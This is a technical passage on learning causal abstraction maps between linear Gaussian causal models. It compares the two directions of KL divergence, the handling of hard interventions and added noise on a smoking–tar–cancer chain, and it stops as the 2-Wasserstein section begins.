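# Closed-form Gaussian divergences as training objectives for learning causal abstractions

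## Two Gaussian causal models, a linear map, and the error between them

Causal abstraction is the study of when a coarse causal model agrees with a detailed one about the effects of interventions. For example, a gas can be described molecule by molecule or by its temperature and pressure, and both descriptions should give the same answer about how heating changes the pressure. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) gave this requirement a standard mathematical form and motivated it with a case where it fails. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL. A diet that raises LDL and a diet that raises HDL can raise the total equally but have opposite effects on heart disease. Total cholesterol therefore has no single effect on heart disease, and experiments that looked for one contradicted each other.

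The map from the detailed description to the coarse one is often unknown, and a growing body of work studies how to learn it by minimising a measure of disagreement between the two models. If both models are linear with Gaussian noise and the map is a matrix, every distribution in the problem is Gaussian. The disagreement is then an explicit function of means and covariances, which gradient descent can minimise. Several such functions are in use. The same maps are perfect under all of them, but when no perfect map exists, their minima occur at different maps. A model with three variables is enough to show this difference.

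### Models and interventions

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of variables, each with an equation that computes it from its direct causes and from a noise term of its own. The noise terms have a probability distribution, and the equations turn it into a distribution over the variables. The running example has a detailed, or low-level, model with three variables in a chain:

X₁ = U₁,  X₂ = X₁ + U₂,  X₃ = X₂ + U₃,

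where the U's are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. The coarse, or high-level, model has two variables:

Y₁ = V₁,  Y₂ = 2Y₁ + V₂,

where V₁ has variance 1 and V₂ has variance 2. For a concrete reading, let the chain be smoking, tar in the lungs, and lung cancer. Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, use a test problem of exactly this shape, in which the high-level model drops the tar and links smoking directly to cancer.

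A hard intervention, written do(X₁ = x), replaces a variable's equation with a constant. This removes the effect of the variable's causes and noise and leaves the other equations unchanged. A shift intervention adds a constant to the equation and keeps the causes and noise. In *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models*, Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve (2023) use shifts because they want to explain simulations of physical systems. For example, pushing one of several masses joined by springs changes its motion, but that motion still depends on the mass's previous position. They also point out that hard interventions mask each other, because once X₂ is fixed, no intervention on X₁ can affect X₃.

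### Why every distribution is Gaussian

Collect the variables in a vector X and the coefficients in a matrix B, so that the whole model reads X = BᵀX + U. No variable is its own ancestor, which makes I − Bᵀ invertible, and solving for X gives the reduced form, the variables as a matrix times the noise:

X = MU,  M = (I − Bᵀ)⁻¹.

For the chain, M has rows (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). The last row gives X₃ = U₁ + U₂ + U₃.

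A hard intervention changes this only slightly. Let D be the diagonal matrix with a 0 for each variable that the intervention fixes and a 1 for each of the others, and let a be the vector that holds the set values, with zeros elsewhere. The equations become X = D(BᵀX + U) + a, and so

X = K(DU + a),  K = (I − DBᵀ)⁻¹.

This is a constant plus a matrix times Gaussian noise, so it is Gaussian. If the noise has mean zero and covariance Λ, the mean is m = Ka and the covariance is S = KDΛDᵀKᵀ. The values at which variables are fixed enter only through a, so the mean is linear in them and the covariance does not depend on them. *FOCUS* (2026), a paper on choosing interventions adaptively, notes the same property for its linear Gaussian model. A shift by a gives X = M(U + a), which has mean Ma and the same covariance MΛMᵀ whatever the shift.

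Under do(X₁ = x), the chain becomes X = (x, x + U₂, x + U₂ + U₃). Its mean is (x, x, x), and S has rows (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 2). The first row is zero because X₁ is no longer random.

Next comes the abstraction map, an h×ℓ matrix T that turns a low-level state x with ℓ coordinates into a high-level state Tx with h coordinates. When X follows some distribution, the distribution of TX is its pushforward, or mapped distribution. A random vector is Gaussian exactly when every weighted sum of its coordinates is a Gaussian number (counting constants as Gaussians of variance zero). Any weighted sum of the coordinates of TX is also a weighted sum of the coordinates of X, so T keeps Gaussians Gaussian. The mean of TX is Tm, because expectations pass through matrices. The deviation from that mean is T(X − m), so the covariance is

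E[T(X − m)(X − m)ᵀTᵀ] = TSTᵀ.

T sends N(m, S) to N(Tm, TSTᵀ). These formulas for the mean and covariance hold for any noise with a finite covariance, and when the noise is Gaussian, the mean and covariance determine the whole distribution. The same algebra gives the high-level model's interventional distribution, N(μ, Σ), and the task is to compare it with N(Tm, TSTᵀ).

### Interventional consistency

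Comparing the two models requires an intervention map ω, which pairs each low-level intervention i with a high-level intervention ω(i). Rubenstein and colleagues call the high-level model an exact transformation of the low-level one if, for every low-level intervention i under consideration, the mapped distribution under i equals the high-level distribution under ω(i). In other words, intervening and then mapping must give the same result as mapping and then intervening. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) presents the same condition as a commutative diagram.

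Rubenstein and colleagues also place two conditions on ω. First, every high-level intervention must correspond to at least one feasible low-level intervention. Second, ω must preserve order. If one low-level intervention extends another by fixing further variables, its high-level counterpart must extend or equal the other's counterpart. The second condition rules out mismatches that the required equalities alone would allow. In one example, X₂ = −X₁, so the sum X₁ + X₂ is zero without any intervention. A high-level model of the sum has the same distribution under do(Y₁ = 0), so all the required equalities can hold even when ω maps the absence of a low-level intervention to do(Y₁ = 0).

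Exactness is a strong requirement. Rubenstein and colleagues consider a linear model in which a group of causes acts on a group of effects. They prove that replacing each group by its average is exact if every cause has the same total effect on the group of effects, a condition that cholesterol is far from meeting.

Exactness also depends on which interventions are on the list. By a second theorem of theirs, removing variables from an acyclic model preserves exactness if no intervention acts on them. In the chain, removing X₂ leaves X₃ = X₁ + (U₂ + U₃). This no longer works if do(X₂ = c) is on the list, because X₁ and X₃ then vary independently, which no hard intervention on the two-variable model can produce. The smoking problem of Felekis and colleagues has the same difficulty. It pairs both "no smoking" and "no smoking, but tar fixed at 1" with the single high-level intervention "no smoking".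 If tar has any effect on cancer, the two low-level interventions lead to different distributions of cancer. One high-level distribution cannot equal both, so a map that uses only smoking and cancer can at best be approximate.

### A map that cannot be exact

In the running example, the only interventions are do(X₁ = x), each paired with do(Y₁ = x). The map sets Y₁ = X₁ and Y₂ = tX₃, so T has rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, t), and only t has to be learned. This map is constructive, meaning that each high-level variable depends on its own block of low-level variables and the blocks do not overlap.

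Both routes put Y₁ at x, so any mismatch is in Y₂. Mapping the low-level model gives tX₃ = tx + t(U₂ + U₃). The high-level model gives 2x + V₂. The comparison is therefore

N(tx, 2t²) against N(2x, 2).

The means agree for every x only if t = 2, and the variances agree only if t = 1 (or −1, which gets the direction of the effect wrong), so no value of t matches both. Rescaling X₃ multiplies the effect of X₁ and the accumulated noise by the same factor, so it cannot change their ratio. This ratio differs between the two models because a unit change in X₁ moves X₃ by 1 in the low-level model and Y₂ by 2 in the high-level model, while the noise has standard deviation √2 in both.

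If V₂ had variance 8 instead of 2, t = 2 would be exact. *Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models* (Massidda, Magliacane and Bacciu, 2024) derives a necessary and sufficient condition on the coefficients of two linear models for one to abstract the other. The paper's notion of abstraction is stricter than equality of distributions, because it requires the two levels to agree for each value of the noise. For the chain, its condition reduces to t = 2, and its formula for the noise then gives V₂ = 2U₂ + 2U₃, which has variance 8.

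Another fix is to let Y₂ depend on X₁ as well, by setting Y₂ = X₁ + X₃. Under do(X₁ = x) this equals 2x + U₂ + U₃, which has distribution N(2x, 2), an exact match. The distributions also match without any intervention. But both high-level variables now depend on X₁, so the map is not constructive, and Y₂ represents a blend of cancer and smoking. Massidda and colleagues prove that such overlaps are impossible once every high-level hard intervention must have a low-level counterpart. In this example, do(Y₂ = y) would require holding X₁ + X₃ at y while X₁ stays free, and no hard intervention on the chain does that. The blended map is exact only because the set of interventions is so small.

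A short list of interventions can hide worse errors. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) recounts Beckers and Halpern's 2019 criticism of exact transformations, that the probabilities and the choice of allowed interventions can mask significant differences between two models. If do(X₁ = 0) were the only intervention, both t = 1 and t = −1 would be exact, even though t = 1 makes smoking half as harmful as it is in the high-level model.

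### Two models of different dimension

When no t is exact, we need to measure the error of each t. The low-level distribution has ℓ dimensions and the high-level one has h, but the usual measures require both to be on the same space. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence uses the ratio of the two densities at the same point. The 2-Wasserstein distance (W2) is the square root of the smallest mean squared distance needed to move one distribution onto the other, so it requires distances between points of the two. Applying T to the low-level distribution puts both in the high-level space. One could instead lift the high-level distribution into the low-level space, but that requires deciding how to fill in everything T discards. In the example, (Y₁, Y₂) places no constraint on X₂.

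Cai and Lim (2020), in *Distances between probability distributions of different dimensions*, study both routes in general. Let P be a distribution in h dimensions and Q one in ℓ dimensions. Their projection distance is the smallest distance between P and the distribution of VX + b, where X follows Q, over all offsets b and all matrices V with orthonormal rows (rows of length one at right angles to each other). Their embedding distance is the smallest distance between Q and any ℓ-dimensional distribution that some such V and b map to P. They prove that the two are equal for every Wasserstein distance and every f-divergence, the family that includes KL.

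Projecting two distributions in the same way never moves them further apart, so the projection distance cannot exceed the embedding distance. The other half of the proof starts with a nearly optimal projection and lifts P back up, changing the distribution in the directions that V keeps and copying Q's behavior in the directions that V discards. The lifted distribution is then no further from Q than P was from the projection.

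So working in the high-level space loses nothing in that setting. But Cai and Lim's distance measures how close two distributions can come when V and b are chosen separately for each pair, which is not what a learner of abstractions needs to measure. For a one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation σ and a Gaussian Q with covariance S, they show that the squared W2 version is the minimum of (σ − √(vᵀSv))² over unit vectors v. The means do not appear because b absorbs them. The distance is zero whenever σ² lies between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of S.

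In the chain, under do(X₁ = x), the eigenvalues of S are 0, about 0.38 and about 2.62. The variance of Y₂ is 2, which lies within their range, so the distance is zero for every x. Selecting X₃ and adding the offset b = x achieves this minimum. The map was supposed to reproduce the whole causal effect, but it reproduces only half, and the offset, which changes with the intervention, supplies the rest. If V₂ has variance 8 instead, the distance becomes √8 − √2.62, about 1.21, even though the map with t = 2 is exact. That map is not allowed because its second row has length two.

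To learn an abstraction, we need a single matrix T that serves all interventions, and whether to restrict its rows is a modelling decision. In *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle*, D'Acunto, Zennaro and colleagues (2025) follow Cai and Lim in comparing the models in the high-level space, and keep the orthonormal restriction on the map they learn. They restrict the map so that embedding a high-level state in the low-level space and abstracting it again returns the same state. They have no interventional data and work with zero-mean Gaussians. The running example places no restriction on t.

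### The abstraction error

Felekis and colleagues write the error of a map in a general form that covers most earlier proposals. Pick a divergence D between distributions on the high-level space, and pick a rule for combining its values over interventions. With noise distributions held fixed, the error of T is

e(T) = combineᵢ D( N(Tmᵢ, TSᵢTᵀ), N(μᵢ, Σᵢ) ),

where mᵢ and Sᵢ are the low-level mean and covariance under intervention i, and μᵢ and Σᵢ are the high-level ones under ω(i). The combining rule is usually an average under some intervention weights q, or else a maximum. Kekić and colleagues average a KL divergence. A follow-up to their method, *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), writes the loss with D left open and lists the Gaussian form of KL among the constraints of the original version.

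Felekis and colleagues prove that if the error is zero, interventional consistency holds for all interventions except possibly a set with probability zero under q. The proof uses only the facts that D is never negative and is zero only for equal distributions. KL and the Wasserstein, total variation and Hellinger distances all have these properties, so when the true moments are known, they single out the same exact maps, if any exist.

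In the running example there are none, and the error is a function of one number:

e(t) = average over x of D( N(tx, 2t²), N(2x, 2) ).

The means differ by (t − 2)x, a gap that grows with x, while the variances differ by 2(t² − 1) for every x. At x = 0 only the variances matter, and for large x the means matter more. As t goes from 1 to 2, the difference in means shrinks to zero and the difference in variances grows from zero. D determines how much each difference counts against the other.

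## Kullback–Leibler divergence in its two directions

For two distributions with densities p and q, the KL divergence is

KL(p‖q) = E_p[ln p(y) − ln q(y)],

where the average runs over values y drawn from p. Because only p does the averaging, swapping the two usually changes the value. Outcomes that are common under p and very rare under q make KL(p‖q) large. Outcomes that are common under q and rare under p add much less. An abstraction error can therefore be KL(mapped‖high) or KL(high‖mapped), and the two have different minimisers when no map is exact.

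### The Gaussian formula

Write m̂ = Tm and Ŝ = TSTᵀ for the mean and covariance of the mapped distribution, and δ = m̂ − μ for its mean error. Twice the log-ratio of the mapped density to the high-level density at a point y is

ln(det Σ / det Ŝ) − (y − m̂)ᵀŜ⁻¹(y − m̂) + (y − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(y − μ).

Now average over y from the mapped distribution. The middle term averages to h, the number of high-level variables. In the last term, y varies around m̂, which is itself δ away from μ, so the average has one part from the variation and one from the offset. This gives

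KL(mapped‖high) = ½[ tr(Σ⁻¹Ŝ) + δᵀΣ⁻¹δ − h + ln(det Σ / det Ŝ) ].

The mean term, δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, is the squared mean error in units of the high-level standard deviation. It is the only term left when the covariances are equal. Diffusion models rely on that case. *Diffusion Models* (2025) states that if both covariances are σ²I, the divergence is the squared distance between the means divided by 2σ².

The trace and log-determinant terms together compare the covariances. In one dimension, let λ be the mapped variance divided by the high-level variance. The two terms, with the −h, add up to λ − 1 − ln λ, which is zero at λ = 1 and positive everywhere else. The trace alone would be smallest at λ = 0, where the map sends everything to a constant. The −ln λ term rules this out because it goes to infinity as λ goes to zero. In h dimensions, the same expression is summed over the eigenvalues λ of Σ⁻¹Ŝ.

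Swapping the roles gives the other direction:

KL(high‖mapped) = ½[ tr(Ŝ⁻¹Σ) + δᵀŜ⁻¹δ − h + ln(det Ŝ / det Σ) ].

KL(high‖mapped) has 1/λ in place of each λ. A mapped variance four times too large gives 0.81 for KL(mapped‖high) but only 0.32 for KL(high‖mapped), and a variance four times too small swaps the two values. KL(high‖mapped) also measures the mean error in units of the mapped standard deviation, which depends on T, so a map can reduce the penalty for a wrong mean by becoming noisier.

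### Which distribution is the fitted one

Kekić and colleagues minimise KL(mapped‖high). Their method, Targeted Causal Reduction (TCR), starts with a simulation and a target quantity Y that the user wants to explain, such as the final speed of a group of masses joined by springs. Y is a known function of the low-level variables. TCR learns one or more high-level causes Z of Y, each a weighted sum of low-level variables, and a rule that turns low-level shifts into shifts of the causes. It also learns the high-level model's parameters, which are the means and variances of the causes, their linear effects on Y, and the variance of Y's noise.

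D'Acunto and colleagues minimise KL(high‖mapped). They take the high-level distribution as given, and both of their Gaussians have mean zero, so the mean term disappears. What remains, up to a constant factor and terms that do not depend on T, is

tr((TSTᵀ)⁻¹Σ) + ln det(TSTᵀ).

T and −T give the same value because flipping every sign leaves the covariance unchanged. Interventions that move the means could distinguish the two maps.

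The TCR paper uses KL because it has a tractable formula for Gaussians. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL used in earlier work on models with finitely many states, has no such formula. D'Acunto and colleagues call KL a common choice in machine learning and statistics. Neither reason favours one direction of KL over the other.

Maximum likelihood better explains the difference. *Differentiable Structure Learning for Cyclic Linear Gaussian Models with Latent Confounders* (2026) shows that choosing a zero-mean Gaussian model by maximum likelihood minimises KL(data‖model), where "data" is the Gaussian with the sample covariance. The distribution in the second position therefore acts as a model fitted to the first. D'Acunto and colleagues fit the mapped distribution to a fixed high-level one, while TCR fits a high-level model to simulation output.

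TCR also adjusts the map, which changes the data that the high-level model has to fit. Likelihood alone would favour causes that barely vary, because a narrow Gaussian can give nearly constant data an arbitrarily high density. The −ln det Ŝ term cancels that advantage.

Learning both sides creates another problem. If we could also choose the effect of Y₁ on Y₂ and the variance of V₂ in the running example, every nonzero t would be exact, with effect t and variance 2t². TCR avoids this by fixing the target in advance, and its uniqueness result leaves only the scale of each cause undetermined. *Unsupervised Causal Abstraction* (Zhu, Mejia and colleagues, 2024) considers the case where nothing about the high level is known. It adds a second loss to the KL loss, similar to principal component analysis, which favours maps that capture most of the variation in the low-level variables and so excludes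 trivial solutions.

### A mean error that the map cannot remove

Suppose the high-level variable has variance σ², and the mapped mean is off by δ under every available map, but the mapped variance v is free. What value of v is best?

In one direction,

KL(mapped‖high) = ½[ v/σ² + δ²/σ² − 1 − ln(v/σ²) ].

The mean error is a separate term that v cannot affect, so the best choice is v = σ², and the remaining error is δ²/(2σ²). In the other direction,

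KL(high‖mapped) = ½[ (σ² + δ²)/v − 1 + ln(v/σ²) ].

Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives v = σ² + δ², the mean squared distance of high-level outcomes from the wrong mapped mean. The remaining error is ½ ln(1 + δ²/σ²).

If δ = σ, minimizing KL(high‖mapped) doubles the variance, and the errors are 0.50 for KL(mapped‖high) and 0.35 for KL(high‖mapped). If δ = 3σ, the variance grows tenfold, and the errors are 4.5 and 1.15. With several variables, the best covariances are Σ for KL(mapped‖high) and Σ + δδᵀ for KL(high‖mapped), and the second inflates the variance only along the direction of the mean error. A map learned with KL(high‖mapped) can therefore have a fairly small error even though its means are badly wrong, as long as its noise is large enough to make the high-level outcomes fairly likely under the mapped distribution.

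TCR also learns the high-level variance, which is in the second position, so this is the variance that grows. Suppose the mapped target has variance 2 in each of two equally likely interventions, and the high-level model predicts its mean 1 too high in one and 1 too low in the other. The best high-level noise variance is then 2 + 1 = 3, so errors in the causal effect show up as noise in the learned model. The result therefore depends on both the direction of the divergence and which of the two models the method can change.

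This is a special case of a general contrast in statistics. *Variational f-divergence Minimization* (2019) notes that fitting a Gaussian by KL(target‖model) gives it the target's mean and variance, whereas KL(model‖target) fits it to one peak when the target has several well-separated peaks. Textbooks such as *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) call these behaviors mean-seeking and mode-seeking. Gaussians have only one peak, so for them the two directions differ in the spread of the fit. *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (2024) describes fits by KL(target‖model) as over-dispersed and fits by KL(model‖target) as under-dispersed.

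The calculation with δ shows over-dispersion but no under-dispersion, since KL(mapped‖high) leaves the variance at σ². Under-dispersion appears when the map cannot reproduce a correlation. Suppose two high-level variables have variance 1 and correlation ρ but must be computed from two independent low-level blocks. Any constructive map then makes them independent. Minimizing KL(high‖mapped) gives each the correct variance of 1, but minimizing KL(mapped‖high) gives each a variance of 1 − ρ², which is the variance of one high-level variable when the other is known. With ρ = 0.8, this variance is 0.36. The remaining error is −½ ln(1 − ρ²), about 0.51, in both directions, so the two maps cannot be distinguished by their losses.

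### The two minimisers in the running example

In the running example, the variance and the mean cannot move separately, because both depend on t. At x = 1 the comparison is between N(t, 2t²) and N(2, 2), and the formulas become

KL(mapped‖high) = ½[ t² + (t − 2)²/2 − 1 − ln t² ],

KL(high‖mapped) = ½[ 1/t² + (t − 2)²/(2t²) − 1 + ln t² ].

Setting the derivative of KL(mapped‖high) to zero gives 3t² − 2t − 2 = 0, whose positive root is t = (1 + √7)/3 ≈ 1.215. For KL(high‖mapped), the equation is t² + t − 3 = 0, whose positive root is t = (√13 − 1)/2 ≈ 1.303. The negative roots get the direction of the effect wrong and have much larger errors. The table gives both losses at these two positive roots, at t = 1, where the variances match, and at t = 2, where the means match.

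| t | KL(mapped‖high) | KL(high‖mapped) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 1.215 | **0.197** | 0.138 |
| 1.303 | 0.206 | **0.131** |
| 2 | 0.807 | 0.318 |

Increasing t from 1 brings the mean closer to 2 but makes the variance too large. KL(high‖mapped) penalises the excess variance less than KL(mapped‖high) does, and the excess variance also reduces its penalty for the remaining mean error. Its minimiser is therefore larger, at t = 1.303 compared with t = 1.215. These values give mapped variances of 3.39 and 2.95 respectively, when the correct value is 2.

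Both maps understate the effect of smoking, which is 2 in the high-level model. The choice between them makes little difference here, because using the minimiser of one direction raises the other by only about 5 per cent. The direction matters far more when assessing t = 2, the map that gets the causal effect exactly right. KL(mapped‖high) is much larger at t = 2 than at t = 1, while KL(high‖mapped) is only slightly larger.

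*On the Properties of Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives the exact limit on the divergence in one direction when the divergence in the other is at most ε. For small ε, the limit is about ε + 2ε^1.5, whatever the number of variables. It is reached when the means are equal and the covariances differ along a single direction in the variable space. If one divergence is 0.01, the exact limit on the other is 0.0115. In the example, the minimum of KL(high‖mapped) is 0.131, so KL(mapped‖high) can be at most 0.226, and its actual value is 0.206. The choice of direction therefore matters little for a nearly exact abstraction, but can matter a great deal for a poor one.

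Zhang and colleagues also prove a substitute for the triangle inequality, which KL does not satisfy. If KL(A‖B) is at most ε₁ and KL(B‖C) is at most ε₂, then KL(A‖C) is at most about 3ε₁ + 3ε₂ + 2√(ε₁ε₂) for small ε₁ and ε₂. The bound is useful when an abstraction is built in two stages, from a detailed model to an intermediate one and then to a coarse one. Sending two distributions through the same map never increases the KL divergence between them, so the second stage does not increase the error from the first. Two stages with an error of 0.01 each give a total error of at most about 0.08, four times the sum of the two errors.

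### Errors in the cause and errors in the mechanism

So far KL has been a single number for a whole high-level distribution. Kekić and colleagues split it into parts with separate causal meanings. In TCR, interventions can shift the high-level causes Z but never the equation for the target Y. The high-level distribution under an intervention is therefore the shifted distribution of Z times a conditional distribution of Y given Z that is always the same. The mapped distribution is also a distribution of Z times a conditional distribution of Y given Z, though that conditional can change with the intervention. The logarithm turns the products into sums, and for each intervention

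KL(mapped‖high) = KL between the two distributions of Z + average over mapped Z of KL between the two distributions of Y given Z.

The first part, the cause term, is small if the low-level interventions move the mapped causes as the high-level model predicts. The second part, the mechanism term, is small if the target responds to the causes as the high-level equation specifies. For Gaussians, the mechanism term compares two linear regressions of Y on Z, one computed from the mapped distribution and one from the high-level model.

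When there are several causes, they are independent in TCR's high-level model, so the cause term penalizes correlation between the mapped causes. If two mapped causes have the right means and variances but correlation ρ, the penalty is again −½ ln(1 − ρ²).

KL(high‖mapped) splits in the same way, but its mechanism term averages over values of Z from the high-level model, whereas the TCR direction averages over values that occur in the simulation. If the high-level model has the causes wrong, the mechanism term in KL(high‖mapped) gives weight to values that the simulation rarely produces.

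The running example shows the split if we replace the hard intervention with a shift. Add a constant a to the equation for X₁, and likewise for Y₁. Then X₁ and Y₁ both have distribution N(a, 1), and the cause term is zero. Given Y₁ = y, the mapped distribution of Y₂ is N(ty, 2t²), while the high-level model gives N(2y, 2). This is the same comparison as under the hard intervention do(X₁ = y), except that y is now random. Its mean square is a² + 1, so the mechanism term is

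½[ t² + (a² + 1)(t − 2)²/2 − 1 − ln t² ].

With no intervention (a = 0), this equals the loss for do(X₁ = 1), so the minimiser is again t ≈ 1.215. For a shift of 1, the minimiser is t ≈ 1.366.

A user of TCR mostly cares about the target, and Kekić and colleagues prove that the full loss is an upper bound on the error in the target's marginal distribution. The proof splits the KL divergence in the other order, into a part for Y and a part for Z given Y. The second part cannot be negative, so the first is at most the total. In the example with a = 0 and t = 1.215, the target's error is 0.021, out of a total of 0.197.

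The converse is false. With a = 0, the mapped Y₂ has variance 3t² and the high-level Y₂ has variance 6, so t = √2 ≈ 1.414 makes the target's error zero, but the total is still 0.239. The map has an effect of 1.41 and a noise variance of 4, while the high-level model has an effect of 2 and a noise variance of 2, and both give Y₂ a variance of 6. The mechanism term detects this mismatch, which a method that matched only the target's distribution could not detect without interventions.

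*Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) extends the use of this loss to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) by trial and error. It treats the states, actions and rewards of an episode as low-level variables and the total reward as the target. The interventions are small random shifts added to each action before the program carries it out. The maps here can be nonlinear, so the mapped distributions need not be Gaussian, but the loss still applies the Gaussian formula to their means and covariances.

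In one experiment, the policy had to swing a pendulum upright. The learned cause separated episodes by the side on which they began, and the policy did earn higher rewards when swinging clockwise than counterclockwise. The task itself favours neither direction, since the physics is symmetric and the starting positions are uniformly random. According to the learned map of interventions for a second policy, more negative torque late in the episode would increase the reward. This is because the policy often failed to hold the pendulum upright and let it tip over in the positive direction, as the recorded episodes showed.

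Another experiment applied the same method to a simulated robot arm that plays table tennis. It linked low rewards to swinging forward too early, and to balls that bounced near the net or travelled towards the outer edge of the table. The positions of 400 balls that the robot missed were consistent with this explanation. These checks support the method's explanations, but they do not test whether KL worked better than another divergence would have.

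### Changing the high-level coordinates

KL does not depend on the units of the high-level variables, or on any other invertible change of coordinates. Replace each high-level state y with Ay + c, where A is an invertible matrix, in both distributions. The mean error becomes Aδ and the covariances become AŜAᵀ and AΣAᵀ. The trace term is then

tr((AΣAᵀ)⁻¹AŜAᵀ) = tr(A⁻ᵀΣ⁻¹ŜAᵀ) = tr(Σ⁻¹Ŝ),

because a matrix can move from one end of a trace to the other. In the mean term, δᵀAᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹Aδ, the A's cancel directly. Both determinants gain the same factor, (det A)², which cancels in their ratio. The same argument works for KL(high‖mapped). Zhang and colleagues use this property in their proofs to turn one of the two Gaussians into a standard one with mean zero and covariance I.

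If we record cancer in units ten times smaller, the comparison at x = 1 becomes N(10t, 200t²) against N(20, 200), and both losses and their minimisers stay the same. The change has to apply to both distributions, because multiplying only the map by ten gives a different abstraction with a different error. In TCR, which learns both sides, rescaling a cause and adjusting the high-level model to match leaves the loss unchanged, so equivalent causal descriptions get the same score.

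The drawback of this invariance is that KL measures errors relative to noise. A mean error of 0.1 contributes 0.005 to KL(mapped‖high) if the variable has standard deviation 1, but 50 if it has standard deviation 0.01. The most predictable high-level variables can therefore dominate the loss, whether or not they matter to the user. For a fixed nonzero mean error, the contribution goes to infinity as the standard deviation goes to zero, and a hard intervention sets the standard deviation to exactly zero.

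### When an intervention fixes a variable

Under do(X₁ = 1), the mapped distribution of (Y₁, Y₂) has mean (1, t) and the high-level distribution has mean (1, 2). Their covariance matrices are diagonal, with entries (0, 2t²) and (0, 2). Both matrices are singular, so the Gaussian formula is undefined. This problem did not arise in the calculations for hard interventions above because they compared only Y₂.

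The divergence can still be defined, because both distributions lie entirely on the line Y₁ = 1 and each has an ordinary density along it. *Inference of Probabilistic Programs with Moment-Matching Gaussian Mixtures* (2023) gives the general form of such a density. This form replaces the inverse of the covariance with the pseudo-inverse, which inverts only the nonzero eigenvalues, and the determinant with the pseudo-determinant, which is the product of those eigenvalues.

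If the distributions lie on different lines, the divergence is infinite in both directions. Suppose the map set Y₁ = 1.01X₁. The mapped distribution would then lie on the line Y₁ = 1.01, and each distribution would give the other's line probability zero. The same happens if the map mixes a little of X₂ into Y₁, because the mapped Y₁ then varies while the high-level Y₁ is constant. KL between two Gaussians is either finite in both directions or infinite in both, and it is finite only if they lie on the same line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) warns that when KL is infinite there is no gradient either, so a learner that starts with such a map has no information about how to improve it.

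The simplest remedy is to leave out the fixed coordinate. The abstraction error described in *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) allows this because it compares distributions over chosen subsets of the high-level variables. If both routes set Y₁ to the same value, dropping it changes nothing, because the whole divergence then comes from Y₂. But something else has to guarantee that the values match. In the running example, they match because the map copies X₁ into Y₁ and the intervention map pairs equal values. If the first row of T were also being learned, dropping Y₁ would hide any mistake in that row.

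Pseudo-inverses and pseudo-determinants can drop such coordinates automatically. *Learning Consistent Causal Abstraction Networks* (D'Acunto, Di Lorenzo and Barbarossa, 2026) uses them to write KL(high‖mapped) for a network of zero-mean Gaussian models of different sizes. The covariances there are singular for a different reason. If all the models in the network agree exactly, their covariances share the same nonzero eigenvalues. The smallest model has at most as many of these as it has variables, so the covariances of the larger models must be singular.

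The modified formula is valid only when both distributions lie on the same flat space. *Differential Privacy of Gaussian Process Posterior Sampling* (2026) proves that this condition holds before using a similar formula for the Rényi divergence, a family that includes KL as a limit. When the condition fails, the result can be meaningless. With Y₁ = 1.01X₁, the pseudo-inverse gives zero weight to the first coordinate, so the modified formula ignores an error that makes the true divergence infinite. If the high-level covariance is diag(1, 0) and the mapped one is diag(0, 1), the formula of D'Acunto, Di Lorenzo and Barbarossa, which omits the factor ½, gives a negative value, −1. Their algorithm looks for a map that makes the two covariances equal, rather than one that minimises this formula, and equality is a sound condition whether or not the covariances are singular.

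Shift interventions, which TCR uses, avoid the problem. A shifted variable keeps its noise, so if every low-level variable has some noise and the rows of T are linearly independent, the mapped covariance is invertible. But do(X₁ = 1) compares the models at one value of smoking, while a shift by 1 compares them over the whole spread of values around 1. An error in the effect adds more to the objective at larger values of smoking, which is why the minimiser moved from 1.215 to 1.366. Shifts also don't help if the data come from experiments that held a variable fixed.

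A third option is to add the same independent Gaussian noise to both distributions before comparing them. *Spread Divergence* (2018) introduces this idea with two point masses, whose KL divergence is undefined unless they coincide. With noise of variance τ², the divergence becomes the squared distance between the points divided by 2τ². The noise does not change which maps are exact. *A Discrete-Time Variational Objective for Degenerate Diffusion and Equivalence to Flow Matching* (2026), a recent application, attributes this to the fact that a Gaussian's Fourier transform is never zero. Adding noise multiplies a distribution's Fourier transform by that of the noise, so dividing by the noise's transform recovers the original distribution.

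Noise makes an infinite error finite, but the size of the error depends on τ. The gap of 0.01 between the lines Y₁ = 1 and Y₁ = 1.01 gives an error of 50 if τ² is one millionth, and 0.00005 if τ² is 1. Noise also changes the best map when no map is exact. In the running example, it adds τ² to both variances of Y₂, so the comparison is between N(t, 2t² + τ²) and N(2, 2 + τ²). As τ grows, the difference in variance becomes negligible faster than the difference in means, and the minimiser moves towards t = 2.

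| Comparison in the running example | Best t, KL(mapped‖high) | Best t, KL(high‖mapped) |
|---|---|---|
| do(X₁ = 1), fixed coordinate dropped | 1.215 | 1.303 |
| do(X₁ = 1), noise of variance 1 added | 1.268 | 1.337 |
| do(X₁ = 1), noise of variance 10 added | 1.493 | 1.513 |
| X₁ shifted by 1 | 1.366 | 1.449 |

How we treat the fixed variable can thus change the result more than the choice of direction does. Adding noise also makes KL depend on the units. If we record cancer in units ten times smaller and still add noise of variance 1, this is equivalent to adding noise of variance 0.01 in the old units. To keep the result unchanged, we have to rescale the noise along with the variables.

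## The 2-Wasserstein distance between Gaussians

KL has to be modified under hard interventions because it compares two densities point by point. The 2-Wasserstein distance (W2) uses the distances between outcomes, so a map that places outcomes on the line Y₁ = 1.01 instead of Y₁ = 1 has a small error rather than an infinite one.

### Couplings and the Gaussian formula

A coupling of two distributions is a joint distribution for a pair (Y, Y′) in which Y follows the first distribution and Y′ follows the second. It is a rule for pairing the outcomes of one with the outcomes of the other. The squared W2 is the smallest mean squared distance that any coupling achieves:

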